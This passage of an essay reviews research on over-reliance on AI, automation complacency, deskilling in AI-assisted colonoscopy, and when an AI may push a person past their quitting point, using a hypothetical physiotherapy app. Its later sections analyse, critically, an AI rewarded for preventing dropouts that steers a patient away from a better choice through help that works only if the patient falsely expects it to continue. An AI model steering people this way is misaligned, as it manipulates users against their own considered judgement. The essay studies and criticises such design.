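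Delaying access to AI help may not improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test that paid for each correct answer. One group had an AI tutor throughout, a second got it only after ten minutes of reading, and a third never had it. The researchers had predicted that reading first would work best. Instead, students with constant access scored 0.34 standard deviations above those without a tutor, while students who had to wait did not clearly benefit. The difference between constant and delayed access was only marginally significant ($p=0.066$), so the result does not establish that waiting does harm.

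Students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor appeared, while those with constant access asked gradually more questions as they read. The tutor could explain the text but couldn't take the test for them, so there were few shortcuts for the delay to prevent. The ten-minute wait also took up a large part of the 25-minute session. A short wait before revealing a chess move prevents a shortcut, but a long wait for an explanation may just leave a student confused. Even with the tutor, the students who gained were mainly those who said they procrastinated less and were less drawn to distractions.

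Rewarding people for effort looks less promising. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people rewarded for effort while learning with AI rated the later test about half a point more effortful on the nine-point scale than people who had learned without AI. People given feedback on their own thinking reported less effort than the rewarded group, both while learning and during the test.

None of these experiments withdrew the help gradually. In the simplified chain, that might matter if people get used to lower effort. Suppose that after each session the patient is used to the burden they have just had, and that any increase counts double. The app halves the burden from 1 to 0.5 at five steps from recovery, then stops helping because the patient would normally work alone from four. The burden returns to 1 but now feels like 1.5. Carrying on has negative value to the patient and quitting is worth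 1, so the patient quits at a distance where someone who had never had the app would have kept going.

If the app instead halves its help at four steps, the burden is 0.75 and feels like 1, so the patient exercises. At three steps the app stops helping, and the burden of 1 feels like 1.25. Carrying on is still worth 2.07 because recovery is now closer, so the patient continues alone. The extra intervention lowers the AI's score by a few points, and an AI that assumes the burden will return to normal as soon as it stops helping would have no reason to make it.

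## Why people stop checking an AI that does the work

As long as the app keeps helping, the patient with the injured shoulder also has to keep checking its work. Suppose the app's AI writes a new exercise plan before every session, and the patient can compare it with the physiotherapist's instructions. Comparing them takes effort right away, but it prevents a harmful exercise only when the plan contains a mistake. When people skipped fraction problems after losing their AI, the skipped problems could be counted. The app's log doesn't show when the patient stops checking, because the patient can still exercise every evening.

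### Complacency, over-reliance and trust

Psychologists described this problem long before language models existed. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley defined the misuse of automation as over-reliance on it, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that automation complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A patient who glances at the new plan while cooking dinner is in that position.

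Someone who rarely checks an AI's work is complacent only if its actual error rate warrants more checking. If the AI made one harmless mistake in ten thousand plans, never reading them would be sensible.

Over-reliance is broader than complacency. It includes accepting a wrong answer after looking at it, and using an accurate AI in a way that defeats one's own aims, as the chess players did when they kept asking for the best move although they wanted to improve. Trust is a belief about the AI, and it doesn't always determine whether a person checks the AI's work. Someone can distrust an AI and still not check it because checking is tedious, or trust it and check anyway because a mistake would be disastrous.

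Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. Someone who never checks a very accurate AI therefore scores 100 percent, even when not checking is sensible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a more demanding standard, in which researchers record people's own decisions before showing them the AI's recommendation, then compare their final results with the best possible combination of the two.

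### When checking is worth the effort

Checking is worthwhile when

$$\text{error rate}\times\text{loss}\times\text{chance of catching the error}>\text{cost of checking}.$$

Suppose an uncaught mistake in the plan does the patient 20 points of harm, perhaps because the wrong exercise strains the shoulder. The patient would catch nine mistakes in ten by checking, and each check takes 1 point of effort.

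| Real error rate | Rate the patient believes | When the loss comes | What a check seems worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | At once | 1.80 | Checks |
| 2% | 2% | At once | 0.36 | Stops, sensibly |
| 10% | 10% | Three steps later | 0.92 | Stops, because of discounting |
| 10% | 2% | At once | 0.36 | Stops, because of complacency |

If the loss is immediate, the patient should check whenever the error rate is above 5.6 percent. If the loss comes three steps later and the discount factor is 0.8, that threshold rises to 10.9 percent. The complacent patient has the same preferences as the patient in the first row but the wrong belief, and loses an average of 0.8 points per plan by not checking.

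Present bias produces another kind of patient, who always means to check. If the patient gives everything after the present step half weight, the burden of checking tonight counts as 1 point and the benefit as 0.9, so the patient skips it. When the patient thinks about checking next week, the burden counts as only 0.5 and the benefit is still 0.9, so the patient sincerely plans to do it.

When an AI becomes more accurate, more mistakes can get through because people stop checking its work. At a 10 percent error rate, the patient checks, and 1 percent of plans go wrong. At 2 percent, the patient stops checking, and 2 percent go wrong. The patient is still better off, because effort and losses together fall from 1.2 points per plan to 0.4. But if one person checks and another bears the loss, as when a doctor checks a patient's plan, the person who bears the loss is worse off, because their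 expected loss doubles from 0.2 points to 0.4.

Checking also becomes less worthwhile when mistakes are harder to spot. If the patient would notice only four mistakes in ten, a check at the 10 percent error rate is worth 0.8 points, so the patient stops checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify. The rule predicts this because such output takes more work to check and its errors are harder to spot.

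People can keep trusting an AI too much because once they stop checking its work, they also stop learning how often it errs. At a 10 percent error rate, each check uncovers a mistake 9 percent of the time, so about 15 percent of patients would find nothing in their first twenty checks. Some of them would conclude that the AI hardly ever errs. A patient who overestimates the error rate keeps checking and will find out that it is lower. One who underestimates it learns otherwise only after a mistake does harm, and even then may not connect a sore shoulder in March with a plan from January.

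### Mazes, explanations and bonuses

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a similar account, in which people weigh effort against benefit, in five experiments with 731 people. Researchers had repeatedly found that people accept wrong answers from an AI even when it explains them, and some attributed this to a built-in bias. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanation often took about as much work as doing the task.

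Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about four times in five. In some conditions it also showed its route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The experimenters used mazes of three sizes to vary how much effort checking took.

| What the experimenters changed | Input to the rule | Effect on accepting wrong answers |
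|---|---|---|
| Larger maze, no route shown | Cost of checking rises | More, from the small to the medium maze |
| Route drawn on the maze | Cost of checking falls | Less in the largest maze, no clear change in the others |
| Route written as "left, up, right" instead of drawn | Cost of checking rises | More |
| Route turns blue after crossing a wall | Mistakes are easy to spot | None accepted, though only 15 people saw this version |
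| 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze | Loss from a mistake rises | Less |

The bonus experiment is the most telling because it changed the pay but kept the work the same. Catching the AI's mistakes was worth a fraction of a cent per maze at the low rate and about ten cents at the high one. People responded to the higher pay, which they would not have done if a fixed bias were the cause. In the last experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues used a method for pricing mental effort to measure the value of explanations. People valued an explanation more when it was easier to follow and when the maze was harder.

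The mazes are less informative about explanations from real models because every wrong route visibly broke the rules of the puzzle. A language model can argue fluently for a wrong diagnosis without making such an obvious error. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce people's deference to AI in medicine and sometimes increase their trust in wrong recommendations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that most studies of doctors using language models look at whether the model's diagnosis was right and neglect the effect of its explanation.

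The experimenters also withheld feedback during the main part of each experiment so that people's opinion of the AI would stay the same. This was a good way to isolate effort, but it means the experiments do not show how people come to believe an AI is more accurate than it is.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical researchers usually call this problem automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to an automated suggestion. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. A patient makes an error of commission by doing a harmful exercise because it is in the plan, and an error of omission by ignoring a new pain because the app did not prompt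 them to report it. Checking what the AI wrote helps only with errors of commission, because the text doesn't show what the AI left out.

The same review describes a randomized study in which doctors using a state-of-the-art language model followed its advice even when it was wrong. In another experiment, with 223 health professionals, correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. This drop in accuracy is stronger evidence of over-reliance than accepting a few wrong answers, because it means some of these people would have got the case right alone.

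Experience helps people catch an AI's errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites older work on radiologists who read scans with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers were right 79.7 percent of the time and very experienced readers 82.3 percent. When the suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8 and 45.5 percent, so even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time.

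These experiments show more about how people respond to a wrong answer than about how often they meet one in practice. A doctor used to a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases may check its suggestions at a rate that suits the clinic but is too low for an experiment in which a quarter of the suggestions are wrong. The doctor would then look complacent in the experiment without having been complacent at work.

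*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no sign of doctors copying a chatbot's output wholesale. Some patients talked to the chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier did no better than chance at telling the notes of these patients' doctors from those of other doctors, and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence that the chatbot did not systematically change their notes, but a doctor who copied a correct summary could produce the same note as one who wrote it unaided. The comparison also cannot show whether doctors would have caught the chatbot's mistakes.

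Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of over-reliance among its participants. It also cites an early study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious of AI would reduce over-reliance but lead them to ignore more good advice.

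### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Relying on an AI could also weaken the habits that checking depends on. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Doctors who get used to the marks may look less carefully when there are none.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. From then on, the centres switched the AI on or off at random, according to the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction.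 Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who use AI continuously may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without it, but they did not measure motivation or attention. They also point out that if using AI weakens unaided work, a trial in which the same doctors alternate between working with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. In this study, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3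 percent, but both figures were below the 28.4 percent that doctors had achieved before it was introduced.

The low figure with AI is also a reason for doubt, because something else may have reduced detection on all examinations. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres used the free capacity to take people from waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), names this increase as a possible cause. Busier doctors may have examined each patient faster, but the researchers had no data on how long the examinations took. The people on the waiting lists may also have differed from earlier patients in ways that age and sex do not capture.

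Other details weaken the case further. The detection rate fell most at the centre where it had been highest, as one would expect if an unusually good few months had ended. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so the AI's effect cannot be separated from the effects of anything else that happened that winter.

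A newer trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
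|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with at most 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once they no longer had it, they did about as well as before they got it, after adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed at any stage, so they may never have relied on the AI enough to lose anything.

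The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the statistical interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points. Pedersen and colleagues also counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size, and a less careful search would probably miss small growths first. The Norwegian trial measured its doctors prospectively and had more than twice as many examinations as the Polish study, but it had no separate control group, and three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. Together, the studies make it worth testing whether AI reduces vigilance, but they don't establish that it does. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the Polish finding and that nobody had an established solution to deskilling.

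### Making people think first

One way to keep people checking is to make them think before they see the AI's answer. Designers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. The software might hide the AI's suggestion for half a minute, or ask for the person's own decision first. The patient's app could ask which exercises should come next, and only then show the plan.

The rule shows why this could work even on someone who underestimates the error rate. Suppose working out one's own answer takes 1 point of effort and comparing it with the AI's takes another 0.1. A complacent patient thinks finding mistakes is worth only 0.36 points, which doesn't justify 1.1 points of effort. But once the app has made the patient work out an answer, the comparison is worthwhile because it takes only 0.1 more.

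But the patient has to do the thinking every time. Checking this way leaves the patient 0.7 points better off per plan when the AI errs on 10 percent of plans, but 0.74 points worse off when it errs on 2 percent. Forced thinking therefore suits work in which mistakes are common or very serious. Applying it everywhere removes much of the reason for having an AI.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with forcing functions, which are design features that make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. They made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but also less likely to accept correct ones. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A commercial app that used forcing functions might well lose users to one that didn't.

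*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared an assistant that recommends decisions with one that supports the user's own reasoning. One participant described trusting the recommendations "somewhat blindly" and felt better able to judge them after gathering information alone. But with both assistants, participants tended to ignore suggestions that did not fit what they already thought. Thinking first may help people test the AI's suggestions, but it may also lead them to defend the opinion they have already formed.

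Making checking easier does not have this drawback. Drawing the route in the mazes led people to reject more wrong answers and made the work easier. An app could mark which exercises have changed since the last plan, so the patient checks two lines instead of twenty. This is the better remedy where possible, but it works only if a mistake leaves some trace that a person can recognize quickly.

### Planning when not to help

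An AI can also withhold advice that would do harm. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes training advisers to speak only when their advice is expected to add value. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a case for silence using a model in which people treat an AI's opinion as independent of their own, even when both rely on some of the same evidence. A doctor who does this after reading the same scan as the AI counts the scan twice. In the model, the AI's advice still helps when it shares little evidence with the person. When they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one makes up for the double counting.

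*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system trained to decide when to limit its help. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. For each question, the system could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. It learned from data on 142 people which option worked best in each of 64 situations. These depended partly on what the person had already got right and on their "need for cognition", or inclination to do demanding thinking.

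Buçinca and colleagues then tested the learned policies on 316 people in a first test and 964 in a second. Policies optimized for correct decisions beat the usual design, in which the AI always recommends and explains. In the first test, people with a high need for cognition got 75 percent right with such a policy, compared with 71 percent for the AI alone and 59 percent for these people alone. Policies optimized for learning, which was measured on later questions without AI, were less successful. Only people with a low need for cognition learned more from them than from the accuracy policy, and only in the first test.

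The gains in accuracy need a large qualification, because the system had information on whether each of the AI's answers was right and mostly stayed silent when the answer was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A real system has only an estimate of its own uncertainty, and if it could detect its mistakes reliably, people wouldn't need to check it.

Their results also suggest that a failure to think is not the only reason people over-rely on AI. Explanations without recommendations led people to accept more of the AI's errors than any other kind of help did, but people with a low need for cognition learned more from the policy that used these explanations most. A person can think hard about a misleading explanation and still end up wrong. Offering help only on request has a different weakness, because people with a low need for cognition seldom asked for it.

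Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, start from the opposite problem, people who stop listening. A driver who hears collision warnings every time they park in their own garage may ignore the one that matters. The model repeats five steps:

1. The AI sees whether a task is familiar or unfamiliar to the person. In the main simulation, the person alone gets every familiar task right and 30 percent of unfamiliar ones.
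2. The AI gives advice or stays silent.
3. If it gives advice, the person follows it with a probability called engagement, which the AI cannot observe. Advice is always correct, and a person who ignores it decides alone.
4. Engagement changes. Advice that the person did not need reduces it by 30 percent. Advice that prevents a mistake closes 30 percent of the gap to full engagement, and so does any mistake the person makes. It stays the same if the AI is silent and the person is right.
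5. The AI sees whether the decision was right, updates its estimate of engagement and plans several steps ahead. It chooses the action that should lead to the most correct decisions, with later ones discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step.

In the model, five unnecessary warnings in a row during familiar tasks reduce the person's engagement from 1 to 0.17. If an unfamiliar task comes next, the person gets it right only 42 percent of the time, even with correct advice on the screen. If the AI had stayed silent during the familiar tasks, the person would have followed the advice and been certain to get it right. Unlike the framework of Nofshin and colleagues, the model needs no separate penalty for intervening, because unnecessary help already reduces the value of later help.

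In a simulation of 100 decisions that alternated between familiar and unfamiliar periods, people got 91 percent right with planned advice, 85 percent with constant advice and 77 percent with none. Across a wider set of runs with the same settings, planned advice beat constant advice by only three percentage points. In most settings, the planner advised about half the time, as an AI would if it advised only on unfamiliar tasks. When people got only 80 percent of familiar tasks right, the best plan was to advise every time.

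Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested the model on people. It assumes that a person can tell what they would have decided without the advice, but someone who accepts every suggestion at a glance cannot do this. The model also cannot account for complacency, because its advice is never wrong and a person who follows all of it without looking gets everything right.

A version for complacency would need to include some wrong advice and a willingness to check that shrinks each time a check finds nothing. Silence might still help, but at different times. An AI should be silent when the person doesn't need it if its warnings are to be heeded. To keep the person checking, it would sometimes have to hand back work that it could do itself. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model of human performance that reproduces earlier findings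 that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. The patient might choose the exercises for every tenth session without the AI, then compare that plan with the AI's. This takes more effort that evening, but it gives the patient a fresh estimate of how often the AI is wrong.

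## When it is acceptable to shift someone's quitting point

The patient with the injured shoulder is five steps from recovery and about to stop, and the app could get them to do tonight's session. Whether it should is a separate question from whether the help would work. The case for intervening needs four premises:

- The patient still wants the shoulder to recover.
- Quitting would be a mistake by the patient's own standards.
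- The AI can tell that it would be a mistake.
- The way the AI helps respects the patient's choice.

If any of them is false, the argument fails.

### Whether the person still holds the goal

Nofshin and colleagues say that designers should apply their framework only to people who already have a long-term goal, and that the AI must neither change that goal nor manipulate the person. This rules out an app that gives users a goal they didn't have, such as running a marathon.

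The conditions are less clear on whether an AI may change how much a person wants the goal. The same paper suggests that an AI could also raise people's motivation or stress the consequences of quitting. In the simplified chain, a patient who values recovery at 7 points quits when recovery is four steps away. If an app raises that value to 10, the patient carries on. The goal is still recovery, but the patient now puts it ahead of things that used to come first. A rule against changing people's goals should therefore also cover changing how much they want them. Giving information is an exception, because a patient who learns that recovery would let them lift a suitcase again may reasonably want it more.

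People may also no longer want a goal they stated months ago. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people found it harder to let go of goals that matched their own interests than of goals they pursued for other reasons. A patient's wish to quit is therefore evidence that the goal was the surgeon's and never really the patient's, but it is weak evidence because people also drop goals they care about. The app should therefore ask from time to time whether the patient still wants to recover.

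It should also ask about the right goal. Riddell and colleagues point out that someone can swap running for walking and still be pursuing fitness. Similarly, a patient who drops the exercises and takes up swimming has left the programme but may still be pursuing the same goal. A chainworld with a single state for quitting would still record this as a failure.

### When giving up is the right choice

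People can want a goal that isn't worth what it would take to reach. *Nudge* and most health apps focus on people who do too little, but psychologists have also studied people who persist too long. *The interpersonal benefits of goal adjustment capacities* describes two tendencies that Carsten Wrosch and colleagues distinguished, one to withdraw effort and commitment from a goal that has become unattainable and the other to find and pursue a new one.

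Riddell and colleagues pooled 1,421 results from 235 studies of what leads people to adjust their goals and what happens when they do. The table gives some of the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1.

| | Letting go of a goal | Taking up a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | −0.25 | −0.32 |
| Anxiety | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| Depression | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| Wellbeing overall | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.26 |

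People who let go of goals more readily are somewhat less distressed but no happier, while people who find something else to pursue tend to be happier. These links are modest, as the correlation of −0.25 between letting go and stress accounts for only about 6 percent of the differences in stress between people. An earlier meta-analysis of 7,241 people, though, found a small positive correlation between letting go and wellbeing (0.08) and a larger one between taking up new goals and wellbeing (0.19).

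Most of these studies measured letting go and distress at the same time, so less distressed people may find it easier to let go. About a third followed people over time or ran experiments, and in those, letting go was still linked to lower distress (−0.12). Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate, partly because studies with clear results were probably more likely to be published. The main limit here is that most studies used a questionnaire about how people usually respond when they have to give up a goal. The results therefore support giving up on a shoulder that cannot recover, but they are weak evidence for giving up on one that still could.

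Help that changes only behaviour may harm wellbeing. Several theorists cited by Riddell and colleagues hold that wellbeing suffers when people keep working toward a goal they have stopped caring about, or stop working toward one they still care about. An app that makes each session just light enough could keep a patient working for months toward a goal they no longer care about.

Evidence in favour of quitting comes from *Heads or Tails*, a study by the economist Steven Levitt (2020). People who could not decide whether to make a change in their lives visited a website and tossed a virtual coin. One side meant making the change and the other meant leaving things as they were. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, and Levitt surveyed people two and six months after their toss.

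Because the coin toss was random, Levitt could compare people whose toss came up "change" with people whose toss came up "stay". On important decisions, the first group was 11 percentage points more likely to make the change. After six months it was also happier, by about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. If the whole difference came from the one person in nine whose decision the coin altered, changing made those people 2.2 points happier. The table repeats the calculation for individual questions, with intervals calculated from Levitt's standard errors.

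| Decision | Effect of the coin on making the change | Effect of the change on happiness at six months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 11 points | +2.2 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Quit a job | 7 points | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| End a relationship | 16 points | +2.7 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Go back to school | 13 points | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Quit smoking | 15 points | −1.1 | −5.0 to 2.8 |
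| Go on a diet | 47 points | +0.2 | −0.6 to 0.9 |

These are the right people to study because someone who lets a coin decide is close to indifferent, and an app's help likewise changes only the choices of people close to their quitting point. If such people tend to hold on too long, an AI that always encourages persistence pushes most of them the wrong way. In the publisher's press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt drew the sweeping conclusion that "we would all be better off if we did more quitting".

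The data do not fully support that conclusion, because some of the important changes, such as proposing marriage, having a child and starting a business, were not acts of quitting. The evidence for quitting comes from decisions about jobs and relationships. The coin barely affected whether people left their jobs, so the estimated effect of leaving on happiness is unreliable, and its size, five points on a ten-point scale, is hard to believe. Two months after the toss, the gain in happiness from important changes was small and uncertain.

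The participants were mostly fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and tended to be young, male and highly educated. Many never answered the later surveys. In *Heads or Tails*, an earlier version of the paper, Levitt (2016) used reports from friends to check who had not replied. At two months, about 86 percent of those who had followed the coin toss replied, compared with 80 percent of those who had not followed it. Levitt doubts that this difference biased the happiness estimates much.

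A bad job also differs from a course of rehabilitation exercises because its costs go on indefinitely, whereas the burden of the exercises ends with recovery. The diet is a closer comparison, and in that case the change made no clear difference after six months. The study gives a reason not to assume that people who quit are usually wrong, but it doesn't show which of them are right.

### An AI that loses points whenever someone quits

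The framework of Nofshin and colleagues never counts quitting as a good decision. Leaving the programme has a positive value for the patient, but the AI loses points whenever the patient leaves. The AI's eleven numbers include an estimate of what quitting is worth to the patient, but it uses this estimate only to predict what the patient will do.

Suppose the patient is four steps from recovery, with the usual burden of 1 point per session and a discount factor of 0.8. A language school offers them a free place on a course that starts tonight and takes up the same evenings as the exercises. The course takes no effort and brings 16 points after ten steps. Today the patient values the course at 1.72 and the exercises at 1.14, so without the app they take the course.

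The app now halves the burden of tonight's session. The framework assumes that the patient then plans as if every later session will be easier too. This makes the exercises seem worth 2.62, so the patient turns down the course. The burden returns to normal tomorrow, but by then the patient is only three steps away and finishes without help.

| Discount factor used to judge | Taking the course | Staying, with one night's help |
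|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 0.9 | 5.58 | 3.62 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 16.00 | 6.50 |

The course was the better choice for both an impatient judge and a perfectly patient one. The AI still scores the evening as a success, because a single intervention prevented a dropout and led to a recovery.

The framework's vocabulary makes the problem hard to see. Nofshin and colleagues call a person's parameters "maladapted" when their best policy does not reach the stated goal. By that definition, anyone who quits has something wrong with them, including the patient who quits to take the better course.

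Designers could add the value of the alternative to the AI's own rewards, but the AI would need a good estimate of that value, which is hard to get from behaviour alone. A simpler fix would be to drop the penalty if the patient confirms a day or two later that they want to stop. The AI could still help someone who is having a bad evening, but it would earn no reward for resisting a considered decision.

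### Whose standards count

A common answer to the charge of meddling is that the help serves the person's own standards. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed steering people's choices, without removing any options, to make them better off "as judged by themselves". In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden (2016) argues that the book switches between two meanings of that phrase.

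People's judgement can be defined as what they would choose with full information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Sugden objects that this definition replaces the real person with an imaginary one. It also assumes that someone who made no errors would have stable preferences, but even a perfectly rational diner might take whichever dish is at the front of the cafeteria.

The other meaning covers people who admit that they are failing to do what they want. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashew nuts that his dinner guests were devouring, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that these guests wanted the help, but suspects that such cases are much rarer than behavioural economists think. Someone who eats cake every day might say that they enjoy it, that expert advice keeps changing, or that they don't believe in being obsessive about resolutions. Someone who defends breaking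 their resolutions in this way has not asked anyone to enforce them.

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, replies that the phrase was meant to constrain paternalism, not to avoid it. A satellite navigation device finds a better route than the driver would, but the driver picks the destination. Many nudges work the same way, such as text messages that remind heart patients to take pills they want to take. Sunstein also asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue with self-control, and 70 percent said they did.

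Most of them agreed only "somewhat". Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, adds that the question was very easy to agree with, since any small issue in any part of life would count, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were a nudge. A better test is whether people use tools that restrain them. Sugden cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, where gamblers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. Even if every lock came from a different person, that would be less than 6 percent of users in a year. The figure could be low because most gamblers have no problem, or because those with a problem avoid the button. Many of the chess players who had help on demand said they would rather train without it, so more people may want restraint when they are trying to learn.

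The dispute matters for the patient because the answer can depend on which of the patient's views one consults. The present-biased patient never starts a two-step programme because, on the first evening, its effort looks like 4 points and recovery like only 3.5. A week earlier, the same patient intends to start, because all of the effort then gets half weight and looks like 3 points, less than the 3.5 for recovery. The earlier view has some claim to authority because it gives effort and reward the same weight, but the later view is the one the patient holds when the exercises have to be done.

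With exponential discounting, the designer has no such conflict to appeal to. The patient who is five steps from recovery thinks at every moment that quitting is best. The designer can call this a mistake only by judging it with a discount factor the patient doesn't have. The next table uses such a discount factor to judge three kinds of help that each get the patient to carry on. Quitting is worth 1 point in every case.

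| Help at five steps from recovery | Value of carrying on at the patient's own factor, 0.8 | Value at a factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Burden halved tonight only | 0.42 | 2.31 |
| Burden halved every night | 1.60 | 3.86 |
| Discount factor raised to 0.9 for tonight only | −0.08 | 1.81 |

Lasting help makes the patient better off by either standard. One night's help, the only kind in the framework, makes the patient worse off by the standard they had before the app intervened. Only someone with a discount factor of about 0.84 or more would consider it an improvement.

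But a person can discount the future steeply and wish that they didn't. The best ground for intervening is then the patient's own request, made in a calm moment and revocable at any time, that the app push them on bad evenings. This request gives the app permission it would otherwise lack, although it doesn't prove that the patient's more forward-looking self is wiser. A patient who shares the cake-eater's relaxed view of resolutions need not make it.

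A person's approval after the fact is a weaker justification for shifting their quitting point. If an app makes someone more patient, they will probably approve of the change because they are now more patient. Sunstein concedes this problem with the example of a sick man who would happily have an operation if one doctor recommended it and happily refuse it if another advised against it. In such cases, Sunstein would look directly at people's welfare, or at what well-informed people choose when they have to decide actively. Sugden doubts that the man's approval would last, because on the way to the operating theatre he may read a website that describes the risks differently and wish he had refused.

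### What the AI can find out

Three patients in the simplified chain quit at the same point for different reasons, and it was impossible to tell them apart from their records or their responses to help. So an AI that has only a log of sessions can't know that quitting is a mistake. It can ask the patient, but the question affects the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in which people's stated preferences shifted with the wording and order of questions, and concludes that asking about a preference helps to form it. "Do you want to give up on your shoulder?" and "Would you like your evenings back?" describe the same decision. An app with a stake in the answer should not be free to choose between them, so a physiotherapist or the patient could choose the wording in advance.

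The less the AI knows about why a patient wants to quit, the stronger the case for help that does little harm if the AI guesses wrong. If the patient has good reasons to quit, offering an easier session they can decline does less harm than trying to change how they weigh the future.

### Easing the task, teaching a skill and altering patience

In an influential 2019 account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons the person can see and reject. Coercion removes the person's acceptable alternatives, but they know it is happening. A manipulated person acts on someone else's plan while believing the decision is entirely their own.

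One way to apply this is to ask whether the help would still work if the patient knew exactly what the app was doing. Saving the patient the trouble of logging sessions would still work, but reducing the burden for a single night would not, because that works only if the patient expects the easier sessions to continue. Nofshin and colleagues assumed this false expectation to keep the model simple and did not recommend deceiving anyone, but an app that followed the policy would depend on patients having that expectation.

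Changing someone's patience can be acceptable or unacceptable. A patient who knowingly practises imagining next summer's swim is using a technique to become more patient. If an app works out when the patient is most suggestible and slips in pictures of swimmers, it may change the discount factor just as much, but the patient has had no chance to refuse.

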